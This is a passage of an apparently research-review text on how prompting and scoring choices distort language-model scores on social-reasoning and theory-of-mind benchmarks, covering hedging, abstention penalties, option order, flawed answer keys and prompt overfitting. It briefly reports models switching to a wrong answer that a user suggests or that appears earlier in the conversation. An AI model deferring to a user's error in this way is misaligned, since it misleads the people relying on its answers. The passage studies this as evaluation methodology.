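The experiment measured style, not whether the answers were correct. Each model received each prompt once, and GPT-4o-mini rated some of its own replies. A person who rated 100 of the replies gave the same score as GPT-4o-mini on 67 and was within one point on 92. The demand for no qualifiers may change how a model presents its view without changing the view itself. Asked whether eating meat is ethical, for example, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered no, then wrote, "You asked for no qualifiers, so I removed them. But that was misleading."

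The factual row may be the better guide for social reasoning tests in which the rules settle the answer, such as ToMi. Factual questions had almost no hedging left to remove. Questions about motives are closer to opinion questions, so a demand for an answer might make more difference to them. The experiment tested neither kind of social reasoning question.

It is unclear why models hedge. *Demands Are All You Need* suggests that people who rate replies during training prefer cautious ones. Yet *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found the opposite bias in a reward model, a program that stands in for human raters during training. The reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03 and statements with uncertain wording −1.86. Strachan and colleagues suspect that measures against hallucination made GPT-4 cautious, but they could not inspect its training. Different explanations may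 be true of different models.

### Does hedging reveal a likely mistake?

Suppressing hedges would remove a useful warning if models hedged mainly when they were about to be wrong. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) tested this in five open models with 142 factual questions and found no hedge in 75.3% of the wrong answers.

Hedging was still more common in wrong answers (24.7%) than in correct ones (11.1%). Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged answers 40%. Sadi and colleagues measured how well hedged wording separates wrong answers from right ones using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer is more hedged than a randomly chosen right one, counting ties as half. The AUROC was 0.56, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

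So the wording carries a little information, but not enough for a scorer to rely on. A confident reply to a false-belief question is therefore poor evidence that the model worked out the belief. Sadi and colleagues did not test social questions, where models might hedge for different reasons.

### Offering "unknown" as an option

The list of options can encourage abstention. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) added "Unknown" to 1,000 true/false logic questions that all had definite answers. On average across three commercial models, accuracy fell from 79.3% to 59.5%, and the models chose "Unknown" 34.5% of the time. Adding the same option to four-option exam questions made little difference.

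The models chose the extra option almost as often when its label was changed to "Triangular" or "Cerulean". One model wrote that it would use "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty. Models also tended to abstain on the same questions when the questions were repeated, so chance was not the main cause of the abstentions.

Ling and colleagues then removed the extra option and repeated the questions the models had abstained on. The models got about 66% right, which Ling and colleagues take as evidence that they could have answered all along. That is only partly convincing, because guessing would get 50%. After the earlier correction for guessing, the estimate is that the models knew about 32% of the answers and seem to have guessed the rest.

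These abstentions also look more sensible given the answer rate. With "Unknown" available, the models answered 65.5% of the questions and got about 91% of those right (59.5/65.5). Without it, they got 79% right. They had mostly abstained on questions they were more likely to get wrong, though they abstained too often for a test that gives no credit for it.

Models sometimes seem to reach the correct answer and still abstain. Ling and colleagues used another program to read the conclusion of each chain of thought. In 40.6% of abstentions, the reasoning had reached the correct answer before the model chose "Unknown". This happened less in larger models. Among the trained chat versions of the open Gemma models, larger versions abstained less.

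ToMi, BigToM and SimpleToM questions usually have two options, like the true/false questions, so adding "unknown" might lower accuracy there. ToMBench and ToMATO questions mostly have four. However, logic puzzles are not stories about people, and the difference between the two formats may come from the kind of question as well as the number of options.

### What forced guesses add to a score

Take the earlier example of a model that answers 80 of 100 questions and gets 68 right. Suppose each question has three options, and a new prompt forces the model to answer the remaining 20. If it guesses at random, it will get a third of them right on average:

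68 + 20 × 1/3 ≈ 74.7

The score rises by almost seven points, although the reasoning is no better. Accuracy among answered questions falls from 85% to 74.7%, because the model now answers every question, guessing where it previously gave no answer. The guesses would add 10 points on a test with two options per question but only 1.3 on HiToM, which has fifteen, so the prompt's apparent benefit depends on the number of options.

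Luck also affects the score. The number of correct guesses out of 20 has a standard deviation of about 2.1, so scores between about 71 and 79 would be unsurprising.

A forced answer may not be a guess, and scoring the 20 forced answers separately can test this. Getting about 7 right, roughly what chance would produce, gives no evidence that the model knew anything more. If 14 are right, guessing is a poor explanation, since random choices would do that well less than once in a thousand tries. When Strachan and colleagues asked GPT-4 which possibility was more likely, it got every question right, an extreme case of hidden knowledge. The answers to the logic questions were a mixture of knowledge and guessing, with 66% right against 50% expected by chance.

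The experimenter should keep the 80 original answers and rerun only the unanswered questions. Applying a forcing prompt or a token mask to every question may change answers that the model had already given.

### Charging for wrong answers

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* why ordinary scoring favors guessing. If a right answer earns 1 point and everything else earns 0, a model that is right with probability *p* scores an average of *p* points by answering and 0 by abstaining, so answering is better whenever the model has any chance of being right. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gives only partial credit. They argue that developers who train models to do well on such tests reward bluffing.

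Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold *t* in the prompt and charge for mistakes:

- a right answer earns 1 point
- an abstention earns 0
- a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points

The expected score from answering is then *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*). This is positive when *p*(1 − *t*) > (1 − *p*)*t*, which simplifies to *p* > *t*. To maximize its expected score, a model should therefore answer only when its confidence exceeds the threshold. The penalty for a mistake is 1 point at *t* = 0.5, 3 at 0.75, and 9 at 0.9. (The paper gives the penalty at 0.75 as 2, which does not match its own formula.) At *t* = 0 there is no penalty, and the rule becomes ordinary scoring.

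Applied to the 100 three-option questions, with the average number of lucky guesses, the rule gives:

| Threshold *t* | Cost of a mistake | 80 answered, 20 abstained | All answered, 20 by guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 68.0 | 74.7 |
| 1/3 | 0.5 | 62.0 | 62.0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 56.0 | 49.3 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 32.0 | −1.3 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −40.0 | −153.3 |

With three options, a threshold of 1/3 exactly cancels the benefit of random guessing. Higher thresholds make random guessing lose points on average. At 0.9, even the more cautious run scores below zero, which is worse than abstaining on every question. That is harsh when a wrong answer has no bad consequences. One divided by the number of options seems a more natural threshold for a test of reasoning.

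Getting a model to follow this rule is harder than applying it to existing answers. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, asked 12 versions of four small open models short factual questions and told them the threshold. The prompt used an equivalent scoring scale, on which a right answer earns 1, an abstention *t* and a wrong answer 0.

At a threshold of 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised this to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the abstention rate by 0.8 percentage points. The models were responding to the suggested phrase and hardly at all to the threshold. The threshold still had little effect when Moon gave the models the probability that a particular answer was right, so that they only had to compare two numbers.

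Larger models do better, though not well. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that Gemma 27B abstained more often as the stated threshold rose. But in a rule fitted to its abstentions, one percentage point of the model's own confidence counted only about two-thirds as much as one point of threshold. Moon also describes a test by Kalai and colleagues in which four frontier models abstained more often at higher thresholds. At thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four still scored lower than if they had abstained every time.

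A penalty in the prompt is therefore an unreliable way to get sensible abstentions, at least from small models. To test whether a prompt has worked, an experimenter needs to vary the threshold and check whether abstentions change with it, because a single added line in the prompt could be enough to produce a high abstention rate.

### Should every question get one answer?

The case for forcing a choice is strongest when the test's rules determine the answer. Elizabeth's belief about the tangerine follows from the story and ToMi's conventions, so "not enough information" is a mistake. Even without such rules, understanding people usually means acting on incomplete evidence. Lisa might have known that the curtains were new and chosen to be cruel, but most readers will conclude that she didn't know, and a model that can't draw that conclusion would be little help to someone trying to make sense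 of the conversation. Holl-Etten and colleagues hope that models could give this kind of help to autistic people, who they argue benefit most from clear answers.

The case against is that some questions do not have one answer. Venugopal (2026), in *A CAP-like Trilemma for Large Language Models*, gives the example of two students competing for a scholarship. One has higher grades and moderate financial need, and the other has lower grades and severe need. The question of who should receive it does not specify whether grades or need should count for more. Venugopal argues that no reply can then have all of these properties:

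- correctness, meaning that the answer follows from the information given
- freedom from bias, meaning that the model adds no preference of its own
- decisiveness, meaning that it names one student

If the question doesn't give a criterion for choosing between the students, the model has to assume one, and its answer no longer follows from the information given. Asking for the criterion avoids this but leaves the question unanswered. Venugopal recommends asking, giving a conditional answer ("if need matters most, the second student"), or choosing a student and stating the assumption.

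This conclusion follows almost directly from the definitions, and the definition of correctness is very strict. A short story can establish hardly anything about a person's mind with certainty, so by that standard GPT-4 was right to call it unclear whether Lisa knew. But asking for the more likely explanation adds a criterion that the original question lacked. By that criterion, "Lisa didn't know" is a well-supported answer, and the model can give it without claiming certainty. The wording "most likely" is therefore better than a demand for no qualifiers, which asks the model to sound certain whether or not it has grounds to be.

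The wording does not help when the evidence is evenly balanced, as in the stories where the remark gave no clue. There, a forced choice produces an answer that looks the same as a real inference. A multiple-choice test normally leaves no room to ask for clarification or give a conditional answer, so the people writing the test have to remove such questions or include an option for them. (Some SocialIQA items have this problem.)

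Models are not good at noticing when a multiple-choice question has no correct option or several. *Instruction Boundary* (Ling, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on such questions, with instructions explaining that both cases were possible. GPT-4o recognized only 28.7% of the questions with no correct option and none of those with several. Claude 3.7 Sonnet recognized 7.3% and 3.3%, respectively. All five models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may do better.

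The same study shows how easily a prompt can trade one kind of mistake for another. Half of its logic questions had a true or false answer, and for the other half the right answer was "unknown". GPT-3.5's accuracy, in percent, was:

| Prompt | True or false is right | "Unknown" is right | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 21.5 | 76.0 | 48.8 |
| With worked examples | 99.4 | 0.6 | 50.0 |

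With the worked examples, the model gave a definite answer almost every time, but its overall accuracy barely changed. If the test had included only questions whose answer was true or false, the examples would have seemed to raise accuracy by 78 points. Moghaddam and Honey's 16 scenarios all had a definite answer, so their test could not have detected such a shift. Including stories where "cannot be determined" is the right answer would show whether a prompt helps the model distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones or just stops it from abstaining.

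## Wording, option order and faulty answer keys

Forcing a choice can change a model's score without improving its reasoning. So can rewording the question, reordering the options or leaving an earlier answer in the conversation. The answer key also affects scores, because some keyed answers are wrong and others are no better than one of the alternatives.

### Wording and layout

A small change in wording can greatly affect accuracy on a single question while barely changing the total score. In *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each question in GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, 100 times per prompt. Replacing "Please answer" with "I order you to answer" changed GPT-4o's accuracy on some questions by as much as 60 percentage points, too large a gap to be luck over 100 runs. But accuracy rose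 on some questions and fell on others, and the changes balanced out over the whole test. Removing the instruction on answer format did lower the overall scores.

Layout can seem to have a large effect. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) report in *Flaw or Artifact?* that labeling the options with numbers instead of letters completely reversed the ranking of four open models on ARC-Challenge, a school science test. They suspected that the scoring method was responsible. Many experimenters compare the probabilities a model assigns to the options instead of reading the answer it would write, and this method has the same weaknesses as first-token scoring.

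Researchers wrote 12 prompt templates and ran seven models on six tests, none of them social. They scored the multiple-choice answers both by the probability the model gave each option and by having a second model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, compare the written answer with the correct one. With probability scoring, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy on ARC-Challenge ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With written answers, the standard deviation was half a point. The average correlation between the model rankings that different templates produced was 0.30 with probability scoring and 0.92 with written answers.

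On math problems, a program that recognized equivalent expressions gave results about as stable as Gemini's, so the second model was not essential. Any method seems to work as long as it reads the answer correctly.

Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity is largely an artifact of scoring. That holds for total scores, but it holds less well for individual questions, as their check by human readers shows. The readers marked one model's answers to 50 questions per test under all 12 templates. On ARC-Challenge, the model was always right or always wrong on 86% of the questions. On GPQA-Diamond, this was true of 52%, so nearly half of the questions changed between right and wrong at least once. Most of these changes must have canceled out in the total score, as with "please" and "I order".

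Changes in individual answers cancel out best when a test has many questions. Moghaddam and Honey's test had only 16 scenarios, so a few changes in the same direction could be mistaken for the effect of a better prompt.

In *Garbage In, Reasoning Out?*, Mousavi, Cecchinato and colleagues (2025) report the closest experiment for social reasoning. They had GPT-4o write five rephrasings of each of 1,378 SocialIQA questions and gave them to five models, the newest being OpenAI's o1-preview. Every model's score shifted, by amounts they call notable but show only in a chart. Their prompt asked for just "1", "2" or "3", which leaves less room for errors in extracting the answer, so some of the sensitivity to wording is probably real. However, they checked only 15% of the rephrasings by hand, and in a question about feelings, a slight change of meaning can make a different option the best one.

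### Options together, apart and in a different order

SocialIQA scores depend heavily on whether the prompt lists all three answer options. In one common setup, it lists none of them. A program calculates the probability the model assigns to each option as a continuation of the story and question, then counts the most probable one as the answer. The model can't compare "mop up" with "taste the food", and the result can depend on the length of each option. In the other setup, the prompt lists the options and the model picks a letter.

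Borchmann (2024), in *In Case You Missed It*, ran a range of open models both ways. These are some of the SocialIQA results, in percent:

| Model | Options scored separately | Options shown together | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 51.8 | 60.0 | 8.2 |
| Llama 2 70B | 50.8 | 66.9 | 16.1 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 52.2 | 70.0 | 17.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 51.2 | 72.9 | 21.7 |
| Qwen 14B | 56.2 | 78.6 | 22.4 |

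The largest gain was 24 points, for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Scoring the options separately also hides most of the differences between models. Gemma 7B appears slightly better than Llama 3 70B in the first column but is 13 points worse in the second.

Published scores come from both setups. Qwen's developers reported 77.9% for the 14B model, and Llama's developers reported 52.2% for Llama 3 70B. According to Borchmann's reconstruction, Qwen's figure comes from showing the options together and Llama's from scoring them separately, so the setup accounts for most of the 26-point gap. Borchmann also notes that researchers had cited low SocialIQA scores as evidence that models lack social common sense. The best models scored about 5 points below people when shown the options together, and about 30 points below when the options were scored separately.

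A drawback of showing the options is that their order can affect the answer. Borchmann mentions that models may favor the first option but does not measure this. In an extreme case, 11 of Khatun and Brown's 26 small models kept choosing A after the options were shuffled.

Suppose a model reliably answers 70 of 100 three-option questions correctly and defaults to A on the other 30. It scores 80 if A is correct for 10 of those 30, 85 if A is correct for 15, and 75 if A is correct for 5. A prompt that changed the model's default letter could therefore raise or lower its score by several points on the same questions.

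The remedy is to ask each question three times, with the correct answer in each position once. This model would then average 80 wherever the test originally put the answers. It would be right in all three positions only on the 70 questions it knows, so counting only those removes the lucky picks as well.

### Wrong answers earlier in the conversation

Models also tend to repeat an answer that is already in front of them. Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, tested this by planting a wrong option, chosen at random, in one of two places. Either the user suggested it ("I think the correct answer is…"), or the conversation showed the model giving it in reply to the same question one or more times before. Nobody in the conversation pointed out the mistake. Three small open models took SocialIQA and a 200-question sample of ToMBench, with these results in percent:

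| Model and test | No wrong answer | One earlier wrong answer | Five earlier wrong answers | User suggests wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, SocialIQA | 70.0 | 65.2 | 51.9 | 35.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, ToMBench | 53.5 | 45.5 | 40.0 | 38.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B, SocialIQA | 43.4 | 43.2 | 29.6 | 31.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B, ToMBench | 38.0 | 13.5 | 6.0 | 9.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, SocialIQA | 61.9 | 58.4 | 49.8 | 50.3 |
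| Qwen3-4B, ToMBench | 57.5 | 52.5 | 36.5 | 41.5 |

With five earlier mistakes, Gemma-2-2B did much worse on ToMBench than random guessing would, which is what happens when a model copies a planted error. (Nam and colleagues elsewhere give Qwen3-4B's accuracy on a first attempt at SocialIQA as 73.6%, so its real drop may be larger than the table suggests.)

A wrong suggestion from the user also lowered the accuracy of larger models, although Nam and colleagues did not give them the social tests. On 43 spatial reasoning problems, GPT-4.1 fell from 45.6% to 17.9%, Gemini 2.5 Pro from 64.9% to 41.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 84.6% to 68.6%.

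Nam and colleagues trained Gemma-2-2B on ToMBench questions with planted wrong answers, then tested it on SocialIQA questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. It scored 51.2%, compared with 36.5% after the same training without the planted answers.

Most experimenters start a new conversation for every question, so this effect is absent from ordinary scores. It matters when a prompt has several steps, or when an experimenter asks again in the same conversation after a bad answer. Earlier answers can also help if they are mostly right. Mousavi and colleagues asked all six questions about a ToMi story in one conversation, which included the model's previous answers. GPT-3.5 scored 84%, up from 73% when each question was asked separately, and o1-preview scored 91%, up from 86%. The other three models each lost two or three points.

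### Are newer models steadier?

Reasoning models seem less easily misled by altered stories. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) wrote new stories with the kinds of small alteration that had made GPT-3 fail. In one, Jake puts toys in a shoe box and labels it "nike shoes" himself. Claude with its thinking turned off answered that Jake believes the box contains shoes, then corrected itself when asked why.

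On each of the 14 questions, a correct answer with sound reasoning earned full marks and a near miss such as this one earned half. Claude got 10 out of 14 with thinking and 7 without. GPT-5 got 9.5, and DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 3 mini each got 9.

There were two alterations that no model fully solved. In one, the container is transparent. In the other, Adu leaves a flower on a chest, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase while Adu is at school. When Adu comes home, he should see the flower, because it is on top of the suitcase and not inside it. Claude called the story a "classic false belief task" and answered that Adu would look on the chest. De Haan and colleagues think the models failed because they could not picture the scene. Claude's wording also suggests a simpler explanation, that it recognized a famous test and gave the famous answer.

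The same habit may account for part of the reasoning models' advantage on a reworded version of ToMi. De Haan and colleagues reprint these scores from an earlier study, in percent:

| Model | False belief | True belief | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5 | 80.5 | 59.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77.0 | 59.5 | 68.3 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5 | 28.5 | 64.0 |
| o1, low effort | 98.5 | 37.0 | 67.8 |
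| o1, high effort | 97.0 | 49.0 | 73.0 |

At high effort, o1 got almost every false-belief question right but missed half of the true-belief questions. A model that usually named the object's original place, as GPT-3.5 seemed to do when its prompt included the rules, would produce this pattern. o1 leads GPT-4o by 58 points on the false-belief questions alone and by 13.5 averaged over both kinds, which is still a real improvement. De Haan and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure how much reasoning adds to robustness.

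Reasoning still helps more recent models on questions designed to mislead. In *BrainBench* (2026), turning on extended thinking raised accuracy on trick questions about social intent by 26.7 points for GPT-5.4 and 33.3 points for Claude Opus.

Current models have little room to improve on ordinary multiple-choice questions. *ZenGen* (2026) introduces the test SoMBench, on which 20 models averaged 94.5% on questions with a single correct option. The best overall score was much lower, at 72.1% for Claude Opus 4.8, because the test also includes harder formats such as open-ended analysis. Progress is easier to see outside multiple choice. *LUDIUS* (2026) tests models on everyday interactions between people and robots. GPT-4o scored 24.3%, Gemini 4 Argon 75.9%, Claude Opus 5.5 80.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 82.0%.

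Cheaper models do less well. According to *Jev-ToM* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna got 65% of BigToM's belief questions right, slightly fewer than GPT-3.5. GPT-4 had scored about 95% on BigToM in 2023 with Wilf and colleagues' prompts, so the setup may partly explain Luna's low score.

None of these scores measures how much a flagship model's answers would change with the wording. On easy items, wording probably has little effect on the total score. Hua and colleagues scored GPT-4.1-mini's written answers on ARC-Challenge and found that it averaged 96%, with a standard deviation across templates of about half a percentage point. Wording is more likely to have a large effect on deeply nested belief questions, since GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 still miss most of the fifth-order ones.

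### An audit of three tests

A model can also lose marks because the test is wrong. For *Garbage In, Reasoning Out?*, two researchers checked every item in SocialIQA's development set (the part with public answers), 100 newly generated ToMi stories, and the 44 stories of FauxPas-EAI, a test of whether models can spot a faux pas.

An audit of SocialIQA found flaws in 576 of 1,954 questions, or 29.5%. Of these, 85 had structural flaws such as duplicated questions, repeated options or broken grammar. Another 361 were ambiguous or inconsistent, for example because they attributed an action to the wrong person or had several options that fit equally well. The remaining 130 had implausible answers or reactions unlikely in real people.

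A program generates ToMi's stories, yet the keyed answer contradicted the story in 50 of the 600 questions (8.3%). Labenz and his co-author had blamed the key for a similar share, 27 of 350 answers. The auditors also found 21 mislabeled stories, such as a false-belief story labeled as true-belief. A wrong label puts the result in the wrong category when researchers report the two kinds of belief separately, even if the keyed answer is correct.

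Only four stories in FauxPas-EAI had problems. One kind was a question that depended on speculation, such as whether a teacher knows a student's parent.

The auditors then removed the flawed items from SocialIQA and FauxPas-EAI and corrected ToMi. Accuracy before and after, in percent, was:

| Model | SocialIQA | ToMi | FauxPas-EAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 56 → 63 | 47 → 69 | 60 → 59 |
| GPT-3.5 | 71 → 80 | 67 → 73 | 75 → 75 |
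| GPT-4 | 81 → 90 | 70 → 85 | 82 → 84 |
| o1-preview | 80 → 92 | 76 → 86 | 70 → 71 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71 → 79 | 68 → 81 | 61 → 60 |

Every model gained 7 to 12 points on SocialIQA, and o1-preview overtook GPT-4. These scores imply that GPT-4 agreed with the key on about 60% of the flawed questions and o1-preview on about 51%. Many of these questions have another answer that is just as good as the key's, so o1-preview's lower agreement does not mean that it reasoned worse.

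The gains may overstate how much the flaws lowered scores. Mousavi and colleagues used the models' answers as clues to where a test might be faulty. If they checked missed questions more closely than correctly answered ones, the cleaned set would favor the models. They also loosened the scoring on ToMi to allow for answers that were too general, such as naming the room instead of the container, which made up about 30% of those marked wrong. The ToMi column therefore reflects both better answer keys and more generous scoring.

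### When several answers are plausible

The best answer to a social question is often a matter of degree. In *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2024) measured this by having people rate SocialIQA options without seeing the alternatives. Five people rated each option from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely).

In one item, Ash "redeemed themselves after retaking the test they failed", and the question is how Ash will feel. The average ratings were 4.8 for "proud", 4.2 for "relieved" and 3.6 for "accomplished". Under the answer key, "proud" is wrong. Someone who passes on a second try could easily feel all three, and the story gives no reason to pick one over the others.

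The top-rated option differed from the key in 28 of the 125 sampled questions (22.4%). The most common problems in these 28 were ambiguity and options that did not fit the question. Most of the questions where the ratings and the key agreed had no prominent problem.

This does not mean that 22.4% of the keys are wrong, because each option received only five ratings and the raters often disagreed. When other people saw all three options together, their majority choice matched the key in over 87% of the questions. Seeing the alternatives may reveal what the question writer had in mind.

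These questions still do much more damage to models' scores than to people's. After setting aside ten questions to use as worked examples, Palta and colleagues compared agreement with the key, in percent:

| | Top-rated option differs from key | Top-rated option matches key |
|---|---|---|
| People | 71.2 | 94.4 |
| GPT-4 | 53.8 | 89.9 |
| Average of nine models | 53.8 | 84.1 |

The first column covers only 26 questions, and individual models range from 38.5% to 73.1% on them. Much of that spread could be luck.

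### Gaining marks from the key's habits

A prompt can unintentionally exploit these weaknesses. Suppose GPT-4 learns from worked SocialIQA examples which of two reasonable feelings the question writers usually prefer. If its agreement with the answer key on the 576 flawed questions rises from 60% to 70%, it gains about 58 marks. Its overall score rises by three points, even though it does no better on the sound questions.

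Errors in the answer key limit the score a model can earn by reasoning correctly. A model that answered all 600 of the audited ToMi questions correctly would be marked wrong on the 50 with wrong keys and score 91.7%. A higher score would mean that some of the model's answers matched the errors.

A prompt can also match the answer key for a good reason, such as stating a convention of the test. Scoring the sound and flawed questions separately is a simple check. If a new prompt raises scores mainly on the flawed ones, it is probably fitted to quirks in the key.

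Sometimes the options alone reveal the answer. An experimenter can detect this by giving the model only the options, without the story or the question, and asking it to choose. If nothing in the options reveals the answer, the score should be close to chance.

In *DeSIQ*, Guo, Li and Haffari (2023) ran this control on Social-IQ, a test about videos of people interacting (a different test from SocialIQA). They trained T5-small, a very small language model, on the answer options alone. It scored 100% on both the two-option and four-option versions without seeing a video or a question.

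They then changed the options to find out what the model had learned. When they replaced each correct answer with the correct answer to a different question, the model still picked the replacement at least 97% of the time. When they instead replaced the wrong options with correct answers to other questions, its accuracy dropped to chance (50.2% with two options and 25.0% with four). So the correct answers had a recognizable style unrelated to the question. They based their repaired test on the second replacement, which resembles how SocialIQA got many of its wrong options.

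An above-chance score from the answer options alone needs careful interpretation on a social reasoning test. Given only "taste the food", "mop up" and "run around in the mess", most people would guess "mop up" because it is the most sensible thing to do. That guess draws on social knowledge but not on the story. In a ToMi question, "box" and "envelope" are equally sensible places for a tangerine, so beating chance on the options alone would indicate a flaw in the test.

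An options-only score limits what the full score can show, though it does not prove that a model takes the shortcut when it can read the story. If a model gets 60% from the options alone and 65% with the story, the test provides little evidence that it understood the characters. Running the control with both the old and the new prompt is more informative, because a prompt that raises the options-only and full scores equally may only have made the model better at spotting the likely option. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, automates part of this work by checking for shortcuts, and SocialIQA is among the tests it audits.

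## Tuning a prompt on the questions used to score it

A prompt can become tuned to a test's particular questions, as well as to its answer key. Experimenters usually score a prompt, read the mistakes, revise it and score it again, often on the same questions. Questions used this way are called a development set. The final score on them tends to be higher than the prompt would get on a held-out set, which is a set of questions kept unseen until the prompt is final.

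Tuning a prompt on the questions used to score it can make the score too high, even though the model's parameters stay fixed and it does not learn the questions. The experimenter may have picked the luckiest of many prompts, written rules that fit particular mistakes, or put test questions (or near copies of them) in the prompt. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) gives this bias as the reason prompt engineers need separate sets for tuning and scoring, although they train nothing.

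### Picking the luckiest prompt

Suppose a prompt would get 81% right if the test had unlimited questions. On a sample of *n* questions, its score varies by chance, with a standard error of

√(0.81 × 0.19 / *n*)

With 400 questions, the standard error is 1.96 percentage points. If an experimenter tries 20 equally good prompts and reports the best score, that score would overstate the prompt's accuracy by about 1.87 × 1.96 = 3.7 points. This is because the highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. With 100 questions, the standard error is 3.9 points and the overstatement is 7.3 points.

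Statisticians call this the winner's curse. According to *Decision System Engineering* (2026), when candidates are equally good, the winner's score is too high on average by the standard deviation of the noise times the expected maximum of one standard normal draw per candidate.

The 3.7 points assume that the prompts' errors are independent, which they are not if every prompt answers the same questions. An easy batch of stories raises all 20 scores together, and that doesn't help any one prompt win. Only questions that some prompts get right and others get wrong can separate them. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, build this into their model. For equally good prompts, if *d* is the share of questions that one prompt of a pair gets right and the other gets wrong, the noise that matters is

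√(*d* / 2*n*)

Independent prompts with 81% accuracy would differ on 31% of questions, which gives the same 1.96 points as before. Prompts that are rewordings of each other differ less often. The expected inflation, in points, is:

| Prompts tried | 100 questions, independent errors | 100 questions, pairs differ on 10% | 400 questions, independent errors | 400 questions, pairs differ on 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
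| 5 | 4.6 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| 20 | 7.3 | 4.2 | 3.7 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 9.8 | 5.6 | 4.9 | 2.8 |

Halving the score inflation takes four times as many questions. The inflation grows slowly with the number of prompts tried, increasing by about a third from 20 prompts to 100.

In practice, some prompts are better than others. If the 20 prompts' true accuracies varied as much as the independent noise in scores on 400 questions, the winner would score about 5.2 points above the average prompt, and half of that lead would reflect higher true accuracy. Choosing the top scorer is still sensible, but it is a mistake to report its winning score as its accuracy.

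The same thing happens when people compare models. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated in *SOTA or Luck?* that luck inflates the top scores on 14 leaderboards by between 0.09 and 3.86 points. On SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 programming tasks, the estimate was 0.9 points. The record on that test rose 13 times in 2025, and 7 of the increases were smaller than 0.9 points.

### How large the effect is in practice

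Hu and Tang had small Qwen models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions. In each round, the model wrote four new versions, and the best one replaced the current version if it scored higher on a fixed set of questions. The tasks were classifying questions by type (TREC), sorting bank customers' queries (Banking77) and grade-school math (GSM8K). When the fixed set had 16 questions, the final instructions scored 13 to 20 points higher on it than on 600 held-out questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

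They also checked their formula against first-round replacements, made before any earlier choice had used the questions. With 16 questions, the average overstatement was 9.1 points, and the formula predicted 9.0. With 64 questions, it was 3.2 points, and the formula predicted 3.8. The formula was this close only on average, and its predictions for individual tasks were off by several points.

Hu and Tang then tested GEPA, a widely used program that has a model reflect on failures, rewrites the prompt and returns the version with the best score on a validation set. With 16 validation questions, the gains in percentage points were:

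| Task | Gain on the validation questions | Gain on 600 held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| TREC | 38.8 | 19.2 |
| Banking77 | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| GSM8K | 6.2 | −0.9 |

On TREC, the prompt improved a lot, but only by half as much as the validation score suggested. On the other two tasks, almost all of the apparent gain was false. With 256 validation questions, the two measures differed by at most 3 points.

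A small development set can also lead to the wrong choice of prompt. In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, Ji (2026) had three copies of GPT-5.5 Chat with different roles judge whether evidence supports a claim, and used an optimizer to rewrite their prompts. Two of the rewritten sets tied on the development questions, getting 16 of 24 right, one more than the original prompts. On 120 held-out questions, one of them scored 59.2%, but the other scored 50.8%, below the original prompts' 53.3%.

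Even the better rewrite's 5.8-point gain is uncertain. Its uncorrected p-value is 0.016, but it was the best of seven alternatives, and correcting for that gives about 0.11. Rerunning the original prompts also changed their score by about 3.3 points. In a repeat with another 120 questions, the gain was 5 points, which is more reassuring. The original panel had abstained on all seven questions that the better rewrite gained. The rewrite included an instruction for the skeptical judge to answer "not supported" when evidence was missing, so the gain came from a higher answer rate.

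*Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) provides an older, much-cited example. Its method gives a model earlier prompts with their scores and has it write a better one. On Big-Bench Hard, a collection of 23 difficult tasks, accuracy was often 5 to 20% higher on the tuning questions than on the test questions.

Luck in selecting prompts could explain gaps that large. Each task had at most 50 tuning questions, and the default settings produced eight prompts in each of 200 steps, or 1,600 in total. At 80% accuracy, a score on 50 questions has a standard error of 5.7 points, so the best of 1,600 equally good, independent prompts would score about 19 points above its true accuracy on average. The real prompts were variations on each other, so the effect would be smaller.

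The tuned prompts still beat most human-written ones on the test questions. The gap between tuning and test scores was also smaller on GSM8K, which had about 260 tuning questions. The prompt "Let's do the math!" scored 78.2% on those and 76.3% on the test questions.

### Rules that fit particular mistakes

Reading the model's mistakes is the most natural way to improve a prompt, but it can inflate the score even if the experimenter revises the prompt only once. A rule written to fix a particular error may describe how the task works, or only the questions the experimenter read.

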